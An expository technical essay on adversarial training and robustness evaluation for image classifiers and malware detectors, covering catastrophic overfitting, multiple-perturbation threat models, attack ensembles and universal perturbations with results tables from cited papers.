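At larger budgets, a model can become more robust to both attacks for a while, then drop to zero accuracy under PGD within a single epoch (one pass through the training data), even as its accuracy under FGSM keeps rising. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. After 80 epochs of FGSM training on CIFAR-10, Li and Yu's network had 88.6% accuracy on unmodified pictures, 78.4% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Random starting points seem to have prevented the collapse in a shorter, 30-epoch run, which ended with 45.1% under PGD.

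Using a larger network doesn't make FGSM training protect against PGD. When Mądry and colleagues trained their larger CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, it correctly classified 95.1% of images under FGSM, 90.3% of unmodified images, and 0.0% of images under PGD.

Li and Yu explain the collapse by the shape of the loss. FGSM's single full-size step is the right one if the loss keeps rising at the slope it has at the original picture. After the collapse the loss curves so sharply that the full step is no longer the most damaging one in its own direction. Here is an invented curve that behaves this way, where $t$ is the fraction of the FGSM change that the attacker applies:

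$$\ell(t)=0.2+a\,t(1-t).$$

At $t=0$ the slope is $a$, so FGSM predicts a loss of $0.2+a$ at the full step, but the loss there is 0.2 for any $a$. The worst point is halfway, where the loss is $0.2+a/4$. With $a=12$ that is 3.2, so the model gives the correct label a probability of only 4%, compared with 82% at the full step. FGSM training uses only the loss at the full step, so nothing in the training loss stops $a$ from growing, and the gap between that loss and the worst case grows with it.

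The theorem's guarantee applies to a perfect search of the attack set. The half-size change is smaller than the full-size one, but it was in that set all along, so a perfect search would have found it. FGSM came close to a perfect search early in training, then stopped doing so because the model changed. The model's failure against a seemingly weaker attack therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

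The earlier result depends on the gap at the current model, which suggests a precaution that takes little compute. After every epoch, a trainer can run PGD on a few held-out pictures, and stop or return to an earlier checkpoint if PGD starts to do much more damage than the training attack. Accuracy on unmodified pictures would not reveal the problem, since the collapsed network had the highest such accuracy in Li and Yu's comparison.

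### What prevents the collapse?

One can search better, or keep the loss close enough to linear that a poor search is good enough. Li and Yu do the second. They measure how far the loss at the attacked picture is from its linear prediction,

$$\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|,$$

and add half of this error to the training loss. For the invented curve the error is exactly $a$, so the trainer now pays for the curvature that FGSM could not see. In their experiments this error jumped at the moment of the collapse. They don't prove that it causes the collapse, but networks trained with the penalty did not collapse.

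These are their results on CIFAR-10, with total training times worked out from the minutes per epoch:

| Training method | Unmodified | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.7 hours |
| FGSM from a random start | 78.0% | 50.8% | 45.1% | 41.5% | 0.7 hours |
| FGSM with linearity penalty | 79.4% | 55.4% | 49.6% | 44.3% | 0.8 hours |
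| PGD, 7 steps | 78.0% | 50.1% | 43.9% | 43.4% | 9 hours |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.0% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 22 hours |

(TRADES is a multi-step method that also penalises any difference between the model's outputs on a picture and on its attacked version.)

The linearity penalty gives a lot of robustness for 45 minutes of training. A version with one further modification reached 50.9% accuracy under PGD and 45.8% under AutoAttack. However, PGD overstates how well the method compares with others. Under PGD, the network with the penalty is slightly ahead of TRADES and almost six points ahead of ordinary PGD training. Under AutoAttack, it is two points behind TRADES and one point ahead of PGD training. Also, plain FGSM ran for 80 epochs and the two repaired versions for 30, so the table doesn't show that the repaired versions would stay robust in a longer run.

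Adversarial training is still a standard defence, and Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, count it among the most effective ways to make a network robust. They also report that, for training pictures near the boundary between two labels, changing the size of the perturbation has little effect on the robustness of the final model. This is unexpected under the theory of the strongest attack. If this result holds, trainers may not need the full-strength attack on every picture.

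### Retraining against a fixed attack

A defender who treats the attack found as final can be misled even when the attacker searches perfectly. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) study this as a game between a classifier and an attacker. There are two labels, and every input is possible under both. The attacker knows the data distribution and the classifier, and chooses a change for each input and label, up to a maximum length. A pure equilibrium would be a single classifier and a single attack where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

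If the attacker faces no penalty for changing inputs, an equilibrium can exist. In one example, inputs lie on a line. Those labelled −1 are normally distributed around −1 and those labelled +1 around 1, both with standard deviation 1. The best classifier cuts at 0 and misclassifies 15.9% of inputs. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.5 shifts all the −1 inputs right and all the +1 inputs left by that amount. This raises the error rate to 30.9%, but the best classifier for the shifted data still cuts at 0.

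Pinot and colleagues consider this equilibrium trivial because it relies on an attacker who moves inputs even when that achieves nothing. They add a small penalty for either the share of inputs the attacker changes or the average size of the changes. The attacker then moves only correctly classified inputs that are close enough to the decision boundary to be pushed across it.

This breaks the equilibrium. In the strip just on the +1 side of the boundary, from which the attacker can reach the other side, all the +1 inputs have moved across and only −1 inputs are left. A best response to this attack would label the strip −1, but the current classifier labels it +1. The argument works for any classifier that uses both labels.

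In the example with two bell curves, the best response to the penalised attack swaps the labels in the two strips on either side of 0. These are the error rates:

| Classifier | No attack | Attack computed for the cut at 0 | Attack recomputed for this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at 0 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Retrained on that attack | 21.7% | 6.7% | 50.0% |

The retrained classifier looks very robust to the attack it trained on, but a new attack fools it half the time. Pinot and colleagues conclude that no deterministic classifier is more robust than all others against every possible attack, and that an attack that works on all classifiers is never optimal against any of them.

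Neither conclusion contradicts the theorem about the greatest attack. In their game, an "attack" is a fixed list of changes, one for each input and label, whereas our greatest attack is a search that adapts to each classifier. The last column of the table shows the results of that search, and by that measure the cut at 0 is clearly the better defence. Their argument rules out finding the worst changes once and training on them from then on. Mummadi and colleagues came to a similar view when they reviewed defences that had trained on fixed sets of attacks.

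A small penalty also does little harm to the defender, even though it removes the equilibrium. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the share of inputs changed, it lowers the attacker's payoff by at most $\lambda$. The cut at 0 has the smallest worst-case error without the penalty, so with the penalty it is at most $\lambda$ worse than the best possible classifier, which is one percentage point at $\lambda=0.01$.

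Pinot and colleagues recommend using a mixture, which picks one of several classifiers at random for each input. They show that for every deterministic classifier, some mixture has a better worst-case guarantee in the penalised game. In the example above, the improvement is at most $\lambda$, because no mixture can have an error rate below 30.9% against the shifted bell curves. On CIFAR-10 they measured a much larger improvement, with 55% accuracy for a mixture under PGD adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training. I would treat the 55% with caution, because PGD gives only an upper limit on the accuracy against a perfect attacker, and they point out that earlier defences built from several classifiers failed against attacks designed for them.

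### When the attack set is wrong

For images, researchers usually define the set of attacks themselves and test against that same set. Defenders of malware detectors can't do this, because the attacker decides how to rewrite a file. Li and colleagues conclude that effective defences often require the defender to know which manipulations the attacker can use, and that this knowledge is hard to get.

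Their survey puts defenders as well as attackers in a partial order. A defender gets four scores, for knowledge of the attacker's manipulations, general tactic, specific technique and actual adversarial files. Like the order of attackers, this one ranks knowledge, not the resulting damage. An attacker who knows more can do less damage when its search is imperfect. Mądry and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with FGSM computed on the network itself, and accuracy fell to 27.5%. PGD, which searches better, cut accuracy to 6.6% even though it was computed on a separately trained copy.

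Li and colleagues trace a history of detectors that looks a lot like the cycle in Pinot and colleagues' game. For example, one attack on Drebin, a detector of Android malware, changed the features with the largest weights. The researchers who devised this attack then proposed a defence that limits the size of any single weight. Other researchers got past that defence with a genetic algorithm, which tries many variants of a file and keeps the promising ones.

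Li and colleagues report that neural malware detectors adversarially trained against one attack may fail against others, which led researchers to train on a mixture of attacks. The resulting detector withstood a broad range of attacks, but not some other mixtures or mimicry, in which the attacker makes a malicious file resemble a harmless one. Such a failure can have two causes. The training search may have missed a change within the set it was meant to cover, as in catastrophic overfitting, and more PGD steps can fix that. Or the successful change may have been outside that set, in which case more steps won't help.

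Sometimes the defender can choose a detector for which the strongest attack is easy to find. Many attackers can add code or permissions to a program but can't safely remove any, since the program might stop working. Li and colleagues describe detectors whose malware score never falls when a feature is added. Adding features to a malicious file can't help it evade such a detector, so the unmodified file is the strongest add-only attack, and ordinary training, which uses unmodified files, already covers the rest. The drawback is that these detectors, like other leading Android detectors, still raise many false alarms, according to the survey.

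## What can be done when no attack in the family is strongest?

Add-only attackers of malware detectors had a strongest attack because the defender picked a detector that made every addition useless. Attackers of image classifiers can change every pixel slightly, change a few pixels a lot, or rotate the picture, and the most damaging option depends on the network.

The two CIFAR-10 attack sets compared earlier limit the largest change to any colour value (the ℓ∞ size) to 8/255, or about 0.031, and the straight-line length of the whole change (the ℓ2 size) to 0.5. Scionis and colleagues also use the standard limit of 12 on the ℓ1 size, which is the sum of all the changes, ignoring signs. Each of these changes stays within only one of the three limits:

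| Change to a CIFAR-10 picture | ℓ∞ size (limit 0.031) | ℓ2 size (limit 0.5) | ℓ1 size (limit 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 |
| One value by 0.1, the rest by 0.008 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 24.7 |
| Twelve values by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

Rotations and shifts often break all three limits. Shifting a picture by one pixel across a black-and-white edge five pixels long changes 15 colour values by 1 (five pixels in three colours). But a rotation can't produce a faint random pattern, so the set of rotated pictures doesn't contain the other sets either.

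In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) show that, for images with $d$ colour values, neither the ℓ∞ set nor the ℓ1 set contains the other if $\varepsilon_\infty<\varepsilon_1<d\,\varepsilon_\infty$. They also examined the changes PGD finds on ordinary networks for four image datasets, at smaller budgets. No successful ℓ1 change was within the ℓ∞ limit, and no successful ℓ∞ change was within the ℓ1 limit.

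One attack can still dominate another without containing it, so comparing attacks also requires measuring the damage they do. For the 2019 paper *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks on one type of attack and tested them on others. A network trained on ℓ∞ changes kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, but only 16.4% under ℓ1 attack and 8.9% under small rotations and shifts. A network trained on ℓ1 changes kept 66.2% under ℓ1 attack and 53.4% under ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks are incomparable because each does more damage to the network trained on the other. Rotations and ℓ∞ changes are also incomparable, since a network trained on rotations kept 82.5% under rotation and 0.0% under ℓ∞ attack.

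### A task where no classifier resists both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that resisting two types of attack at once is sometimes impossible. They use an artificial task in which the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$ is tiny. Each of these features alone predicts the label only weakly, but their sum predicts it well.

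The ℓ∞ attacker may shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, and the ℓ1 attacker may make changes that sum to 2. With $d=10{,}000$, $\alpha=2$ and $p=95\%$, these are the error rates of three simple classifiers:

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of $x_0$ | 5% | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Sign of the sum of the other features | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% | 50.1% |
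| Always $+1$ | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

By their theorem, no classifier can have an average error rate below 50% over the two attacks. In one proof, the ℓ∞ attacker shifts all the small features by $2\eta$ against the label, so that they look like features of the opposite label, and the ℓ1 attacker uses its whole budget to reverse $x_0$. An input labelled $+1$ after the ℓ∞ attack then looks like an input labelled $-1$ after the ℓ1 attack, because in both, $x_0$ is distributed as it normally is for $+1$ and the other features as they normally are for $-1$. The classifier can't tell these inputs apart, so its error rates on them sum to 1. The same is true with the labels swapped, so the four error rates average one half.

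A slightly weaker limit provably holds for ℓ∞ changes and rotations. In the proof, the features form a grid, so that a small rotation or shift moves $x_0$ to one of $N$ positions. The average error is then at least one half minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. A classifier that ignored all $N$ positions would rely only on the small features, which the ℓ∞ attacker controls.

The impossibility depends on the budgets. If we cut the ℓ∞ budget in the example from 0.04 to 0.01, classifying by the sum of the small features gives an error rate of 16% under ℓ∞ attack and still 2.4% under ℓ1 attack. The example's data are also far simpler than photographs, and Tramèr and Boneh only conjecture that real networks are vulnerable because they learn features with similar properties.

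### Training against the union

When a family has no greatest attack, a defender can train against the universal attack set, which means facing an adversary who picks the worst type of attack for each picture. If $R_k$ is the error rate under attack type $k$, this adversary's error rate $R_U$ satisfies

$$\max_k R_k\ \le\ R_U\ \le\ \min\Big(1,\ \sum_k R_k\Big).$$

The error rate reaches the upper bound when no two attackers fool the classifier on the same picture, as in the earlier two-picture example. Real networks seem to be much closer to the lower bound. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worse of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 for each picture, its error rates were 34.3% under ℓ∞ attack and 37.5% under ℓ1 attack. When the attacker could use either attack on each picture, the error rate was 38.9%, close to the lower bound of 37.5% and far below the upper bound of 71.8%. Most pictures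 were therefore vulnerable to both types of attack or to neither.

The defender can average the losses from the different attack types, or train only on the type with the highest loss for each picture. Tramèr and Boneh tried both on handwritten digits, with these accuracies:

| Trained on | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
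| ℓ2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Average of all three | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| Worst of the three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Both methods are far better than training on a single type, but they fall short of the best possible accuracy under the union. That would be 71.8%, if one network could match the best specialist under each attack and the attacks succeeded on the same digits as far as possible. The shortfall was smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 61.1% against a possible 66.2% for ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and 65.7% against a possible 71.0% for ℓ∞ and rotations. Those networks classified all their attacked training pictures correctly, so they fall short only on new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks found no features that resist both attacks and so memorised the training data.

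Poor search explains part of the result for digits. Most pixels in these pictures are exactly zero (black), and the networks learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a black pixel past the threshold, which an ℓ∞ attacker can't, but the loss is flat below the threshold, so the gradient doesn't show that pushing further would help. PGD therefore missed damaging changes during training. Tramèr and Boneh found them with attacks that use only the network's predicted labels.

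### Average, maximum or adversarial weights?

Training on the worst type for each picture can be unstable, because a small change in the parameters may switch training from one type to another. In 2021 Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, proposed a compromise. An adversary assigns weights $w_k$ to the $K$ attack types, which are non-negative and sum to 1, and pays a penalty for uneven weights:

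$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{k} w_kL_k-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_k\Big(w_k-\frac1K\Big)^2.$$

With $\gamma=0$, all the weight goes to the attack with the highest loss, and as $\gamma$ grows, the weights approach equality. Suppose two attacks cause losses of 1.0 and 0.6 on a picture. At $\gamma=1$ the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and at $\gamma=0.4$ or below the first attack gets all the weight.

They compared this with other methods on CIFAR-10. One of these, MSD, comes from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. It tries a step of each type at every iteration of PGD and keeps the most damaging one. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack, with budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12:

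| Training method | Unmodified | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 47.8% | 57.5% | 13.7% | 12.8% |
| Worst type for each picture | 81.0% | 39.2% | 62.0% | 36.0% | 30.8% |
| Average | 84.6% | 40.7% | 65.5% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.4% | 64.9% | 52.4% | 44.1% |
| Adversarial weights | 81.5% | 46.9% | 64.4% | 52.3% | 46.2% |

Training on the worst type did almost ten points worse under the union than training on the average, although in theory it should minimise that error. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments it had done slightly better. The ℓ1 search used in training may be responsible, because a network trained on ℓ1 changes alone had only 1.4% accuracy under the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack. If a search misses the damaging changes of one type, that type rarely looks like the worst, so training only on the apparent worst neglects it, while training on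 the average still gives it a share.

Training with adversarial weights scores only 0.9 points lower under ℓ∞ attack than training on ℓ∞ alone, so the conflict between attack types seems milder on real pictures than in the artificial task. Wang and colleagues report that their method takes 15% longer than using the average or the maximum. However, all these methods run a separate search, or at least a separate step, for every attack type, so the computation grows with the number of types.

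More recent measurements complicate the case for training on the union. In 2026 Scionis and colleagues tested 20 published CIFAR-10 defences with stronger ensembles of attacks. Here are four of them at the standard budgets:

| Network trained on | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 66.7% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| ℓ2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| ℓ1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| All three | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

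The network trained on ℓ2 alone did better under every attack than the one trained on all three. The networks differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that training on all three is counterproductive. But for a defender choosing among available networks, the one trained on the most attacks may not be the most robust.

The fourth network comes from the team that devised MSD. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack is 36.0%, well below the 44.4% that Wang and colleagues report for MSD, so comparisons between papers are rough. If the 46.2% accuracy for adversarial weights holds up under stronger attacks, that method beats all four networks under the union, because a network's accuracy under the union can't exceed its lowest accuracy in the table.

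### When the extremes cover what lies between them

An attacker could also combine attack types, such as by rotating a picture slightly and then adding noise. Tramèr and Boneh model this by letting the attacker use a fraction $\beta$ of one budget and $1-\beta$ of the other. For ℓ∞ changes and rotations, the combined attack cut accuracy from 65.7% under the union to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

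An attacker gains nothing by combining the two kinds of pixel change against a linear classifier. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker can lower the margin by at most $a$ and the ℓ1 attacker by at most $b$. A combination that uses a fraction $\beta$ of the ℓ∞ budget and $1-\beta$ of the ℓ1 budget lowers it by at most $\beta a+(1-\beta)b$, which is never more than the larger of $a$ and $b$. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that their CIFAR-10 network behaves much like a linear one near each picture, though the three-point drop suggests that the resemblance is imperfect. Combinations that include rotations can help the attacker even against a linear classifier. In the artificial task, half as many positions for hiding $x_0$ still allow more than half of the damage, so the attacker gains by splitting the budget.

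The combinations of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes form the convex hull of the two attack sets, the smallest convex set that contains both. Croce and Hein use this hull to show that a linear classifier that resists both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks also resists ℓ2 attacks. The pictures that a linear classifier gives one label form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. If a half-space contains both attack sets, it also contains their convex hull.

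The size of the ℓ2 ball that fits inside follows from the weights. Let $m$ be the margin on the unattacked picture. As in the earlier linear example, the ℓ∞ attacker lowers it by up to $\varepsilon_\infty\sum_i|w_i|$. The ℓ1 attacker does best by spending its whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight, and lowers it by $\varepsilon_1\max_i|w_i|$. If neither can lower it by more than $m$, then

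$$\sum_i w_i^2\ \le\ \max_i|w_i|\cdot\sum_i|w_i|\ \le\ \frac{m}{\varepsilon_1}\cdot\frac{m}{\varepsilon_\infty}.$$

An ℓ2 attacker with budget $r$ lowers the margin by $r\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, which is at most $m$ as long as $r\le\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$. The exact radius in Croce and Hein's theorem is

$$r=\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^2}},$$

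where $\alpha$ is now the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$. When the ratio is a whole number, this equals $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$.

At the standard CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 and 8/255, the radius is about 0.61. A linear classifier that resists both extremes therefore resists the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 as well, assuming that colour values may take any number. For an arbitrary classifier, the guarantee covers only ℓ2 changes that lie in one of the two sets. Croce and Hein show that this radius is

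$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2+\frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}},$$

or about 0.22 with 3,072 colour values. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can therefore make changes that neither guarantee covers.

A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of these units divides the space of pictures into regions with flat sides and is linear inside each one. For a correctly classified picture, let $\rho_1$ be the smaller of its ℓ1 distances to the nearest side of its region and to the nearest decision boundary of that region's linear function, and let $\rho_\infty$ be the same quantity for ℓ∞ distances. The convex hull argument then works inside the region, and no ℓ2 change shorter than $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_\infty}$ can alter the label. For example, if the distances are 1 and 0.01, the picture is safe from ℓ2 changes up to 0.1. Outside the region the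 network follows a different linear function, so the argument no longer applies.

Croce and Hein therefore train networks to have large linear regions around the training pictures. They add a penalty whenever the sides of a region or the decision boundaries come too close to a picture in ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distance. They then bound the error rate under the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks from both sides. Attacks give a lower bound, and verification methods, which prove for some pictures that no allowed change works, give an upper bound:

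| Dataset and training | Error, unmodified | Lower bound under union | Upper bound under union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, adversarial training on all three | 0.8% | 4.9% | 100% |
| Digits, large linear regions | 3.0% | 12.4% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training on all three | 35.4% | 57.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, large linear regions | 47.0% | 63.8% | 64.6% |

The adversarially trained networks may well be more robust, but the verification methods could not prove robustness for any picture. The CIFAR-10 network with large linear regions provably resists all three attacks on 35.4% of pictures, but its error rate is 47% even without an attack. The ℓ∞ budget was also only 2/255, a quarter of the standard one.

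### Combining attack algorithms

Attack algorithms can be incomparable even when they search the same attack set. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that compares 102 attacks on nine networks. Every attack gets the same number of queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass. For each network, AttackBench scores the attacks against the best result of the whole pool, as in the earlier comparison with AutoAttack. The final ranking averages these scores over the networks, so an attack that does well on only some of them ranks low.

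An attack's implementation can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. APGD, a version of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. A defender who used the second library could easily conclude that the network was robust when the attack was badly implemented.

An evaluator can again pool the attacks, by running several algorithms on each picture and keeping the smallest change that works. This ensemble does at least as well as every member against every network, but running every algorithm in full is too slow. Scionis and colleagues start with an empty ensemble and consider giving each algorithm more queries, up to 1,000 per run. They divide the resulting gain in average score by the number of extra queries, make the addition with the highest result, and repeat until they have used up the total number of queries allowed. Some algorithms get only 100 or 200 queries,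 because a longer run would rarely improve on the other members.

They built their ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, the ensemble scored at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks for ℓ1, on 12 for ℓ2 and on 10 for ℓ∞. At the single standard ℓ∞ budget, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13, so AutoAttack remains a good choice for that test.

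More queries can only lower a network's measured robustness. Scionis and colleagues therefore suggest rejecting a new defence early if its accuracy after 4,000 queries is already below that of an established defence after 12,000. This saves computation, but the established defence's accuracy is also only an upper limit on its robustness, and a better attack might lower it below the new defence's.

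The scores compare each ensemble with the best result from the algorithms in the pool, but that result may be far from the true worst case. All the algorithms in Scionis and colleagues' pool use gradients, which gave no useful direction on Tramèr and Boneh's digit networks. On those networks, an ensemble from this pool could score near 100% and still badly overstate robustness.

### Attacks that nobody has listed

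So far the defender has known which types of attack to pool. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* studies what a defender can learn without a description of the attack set. In one version of the problem, the defender has a perfect attack oracle, a procedure that takes a classifier and an input and either returns an allowed change that fools the classifier or confirms that there is none. A defender with a perfect oracle for each of several attack types can call them in turn, which gives a perfect oracle for the union of those types.

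In another version, the defender watches a real attacker. Whenever an attack succeeds, the defender sees the changed input, learns its correct label and updates the classifier. Suppose a filter blocks uploads whose score exceeds a threshold, and one of the 256 possible thresholds would withstand everything the attacker can do. The defender keeps a list of the thresholds consistent with all past inputs and always uses the middle one. Every successful attack rules out at least half of the list, so at most eight attacks can succeed, however large the unknown attack set is.

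The paper shows that learning with a perfect oracle is possible in general exactly when some learner makes only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence of examples that fits a classifier in the class. This condition is demanding. If the classifiers are thresholds that can be any real number, an adversary can force mistakes forever by choosing examples between the thresholds that still fit the earlier ones. Perfect oracles are also usually impossible to compute. With an imperfect attack algorithm, the paper's guarantee of a low error rate covers only future attacks from that same algorithm, and only if the algorithm doesn't adapt.

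For large networks, a practical option is to update an existing model when a new attack appears. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, allow the defender a grace period after each discovery, during which the worst-case loss over all known attacks may reach a higher limit than is allowed afterwards. They train for 100 epochs on the first attack and fine-tune for 10 epochs when another appears. Training only on the newest attack makes the network lose some of its resistance to earlier ones, so some of their methods also train on old attacks. One method picks an attack for each batch with a probability proportional to its recent average loss. For example, if two known attacks have losses of 0.6 and 0.3, it picks the first with probability 2/3.

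They also penalise the network when an attack moves its logits (the scores it computes for each label) far from their values on the unmodified picture. They justify this with a bound on the difference between the losses under two attacks. The difference is at most a constant times the sum of the average distances that the two attacks can move the logits, plus a sampling error. But a defender who hasn't seen the second attack can directly reduce only the first distance, so the bound doesn't guarantee resistance to new attacks.

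In experiments, the penalty raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the union of ℓ2 changes, small spatial distortions and colour changes by 5.48%. In separate fine-tuning tests, the gain under the union was as high as 7.85%.

When there is no strongest attacker, analysts of cryptographic protocols also report every maximal threat model that a protocol withstands. A threat model is maximal if the protocol withstands it but fails once the attacker gains any further capability. Suppose an attacker of a messaging protocol might steal long-term keys, read a device's temporary memory or predict its random numbers. The protocol withstands an attacker who does both of the first two or only the third, but fails if the attacker combines the third with either of the others. The analyst reports two maximal threat models, one in which the attacker steals keys and reads memory, and one in which the attacker only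 predicts random numbers. A reader can infer that the protocol also withstands an attacker who only steals keys.

To do the same for image classifiers, we would have to decide what counts as withstanding an attack. If we require 50% accuracy, the ℓ∞-trained network in the 2026 table withstands the ℓ∞ attack (66.7%) and the ℓ2 attack (62.7%) separately. We can't list the two together without measuring accuracy against both at once, which could be as low as 29.4% if the attacks succeed on different pictures. Even the separate entries are provisional, since a better search might push either accuracy below 50%. The network's failure under ℓ1 attack is certain for the tested pictures, because the attacks found changes that fool it.

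## What does worst-case defence cost when the real attack is weaker?

Even when a family of attacks has a strongest member, the attack that arrives may be a weaker one. Here are two defences with invented losses:

| Defence | Strong attack | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| S | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The strong attack does more damage to both defences, so it dominates the weak one. R is the worst-case choice, and its guarantee transfers to the weak attack, so R loses at most 0.4 under either attack. But R is a poor choice if only the weak attack occurs, because S would lose 0.25 less. The proof that the guarantee transfers compares two attacks on the same defence, not two defences under the weak attack, so R can have a valid guarantee and still be far from optimal against the weak attack.

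If the strong attack comes with probability $q$, the average loss is $0.35+0.05q$ for R and $0.1+0.5q$ for S, so S is better on average whenever $q$ is below 5/9. A defender could also minimise the largest regret, where regret is the loss in excess of the best defence's loss against the same attack. R's largest regret is 0.25 (under the weak attack) and S's is 0.2 (under the strong one), so this defender picks S, even though S has the larger worst-case loss.

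### One change for every picture

Universal perturbations, such as the sticker on a camera, are a good test of this cost because they can't adapt to each picture. Let $\rho_{\text{exp}}$ be a classifier's average loss without an attack, $\rho_{\text{uni}}$ its average loss under the most damaging fixed change, and $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ its average loss when the attacker picks a change for each picture. If the attacker may also leave pictures alone, then

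$$\rho_{\text{exp}}\ \le\ \rho_{\text{uni}}=\max_{\xi\in S}\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\xi,y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]=\rho_{\text{adv}}.$$

This is the earlier argument in symbols. The fixed change can be zero, and an attacker who can tailor changes can also use the same one every time. If its attack algorithm searches well for damaging changes, ordinary adversarial training lowers $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ and therefore lowers an upper limit on the damage from stickers.

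The limit can be well above the actual error rate. In the earlier example with two bell curves and a cut at 0, the error rate was 15.9% without an attack and 30.9% when the attacker could move each input separately by up to 0.5. A fixed shift of 0.5 raises the error rate to only 18.8%, because it pushes one class towards the cut but the other away from it. In this example the cut at 0 is the best classifier in all three cases, so preparing for the stronger attacker doesn't increase the error rate in the other two.

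Worst-case defence does have a drawback on photographs. Mummadi and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on a weighted sum of the losses on unmodified and attacked pictures, using many weights and budgets. They then searched for the smallest budget, measured in levels out of 255, at which one fixed change misled the network on at least 75% of test pictures.

They also tried a way to prepare for fixed changes that sacrifices less, which they call shared adversarial training. It splits each training batch into groups and computes one change per group instead of one per picture. For example, suppose that one change fools pictures 1 and 2, another fools only picture 3, and another fools only picture 4. An attacker who picks a change for each picture fools all four. The attacker fools three with one change for pictures 1 and 2 and one for pictures 3 and 4, and fools two with a single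 change for all four.

If $\rho^{(s)}$ is the average loss with groups of $s$ pictures, then

$$\rho_{\text{adv}}=\rho^{(1)}\ \ge\ \rho^{(2)}\ \ge\ \rho^{(4)}\ \ge\ \dots\ \ge\ \rho_{\text{uni}}.$$

Any change the attacker picks for a merged group was already available to each half, so merging two groups can't help the attacker. Larger groups therefore give a tighter limit on the damage from fixed changes (again assuming a nearly perfect search). Larger groups also take no extra time. An epoch took 189 seconds with either method, compared with more than 3,000 for two earlier defences that compute universal perturbations in advance.

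These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Changes used in training | Accuracy, unmodified | Budget needed to mislead 75% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| One per picture | 91.6% | 31.6 |
| One per 64 pictures | 91.6% | 38.1 |
| One per picture | 89.1% | 42.1 |
| One per 64 pictures | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| One per picture | 83.0% | 50.6 |
| One per 64 pictures | 84.1% | 51.1 |
| One per picture | 64.2% | 95.6 |

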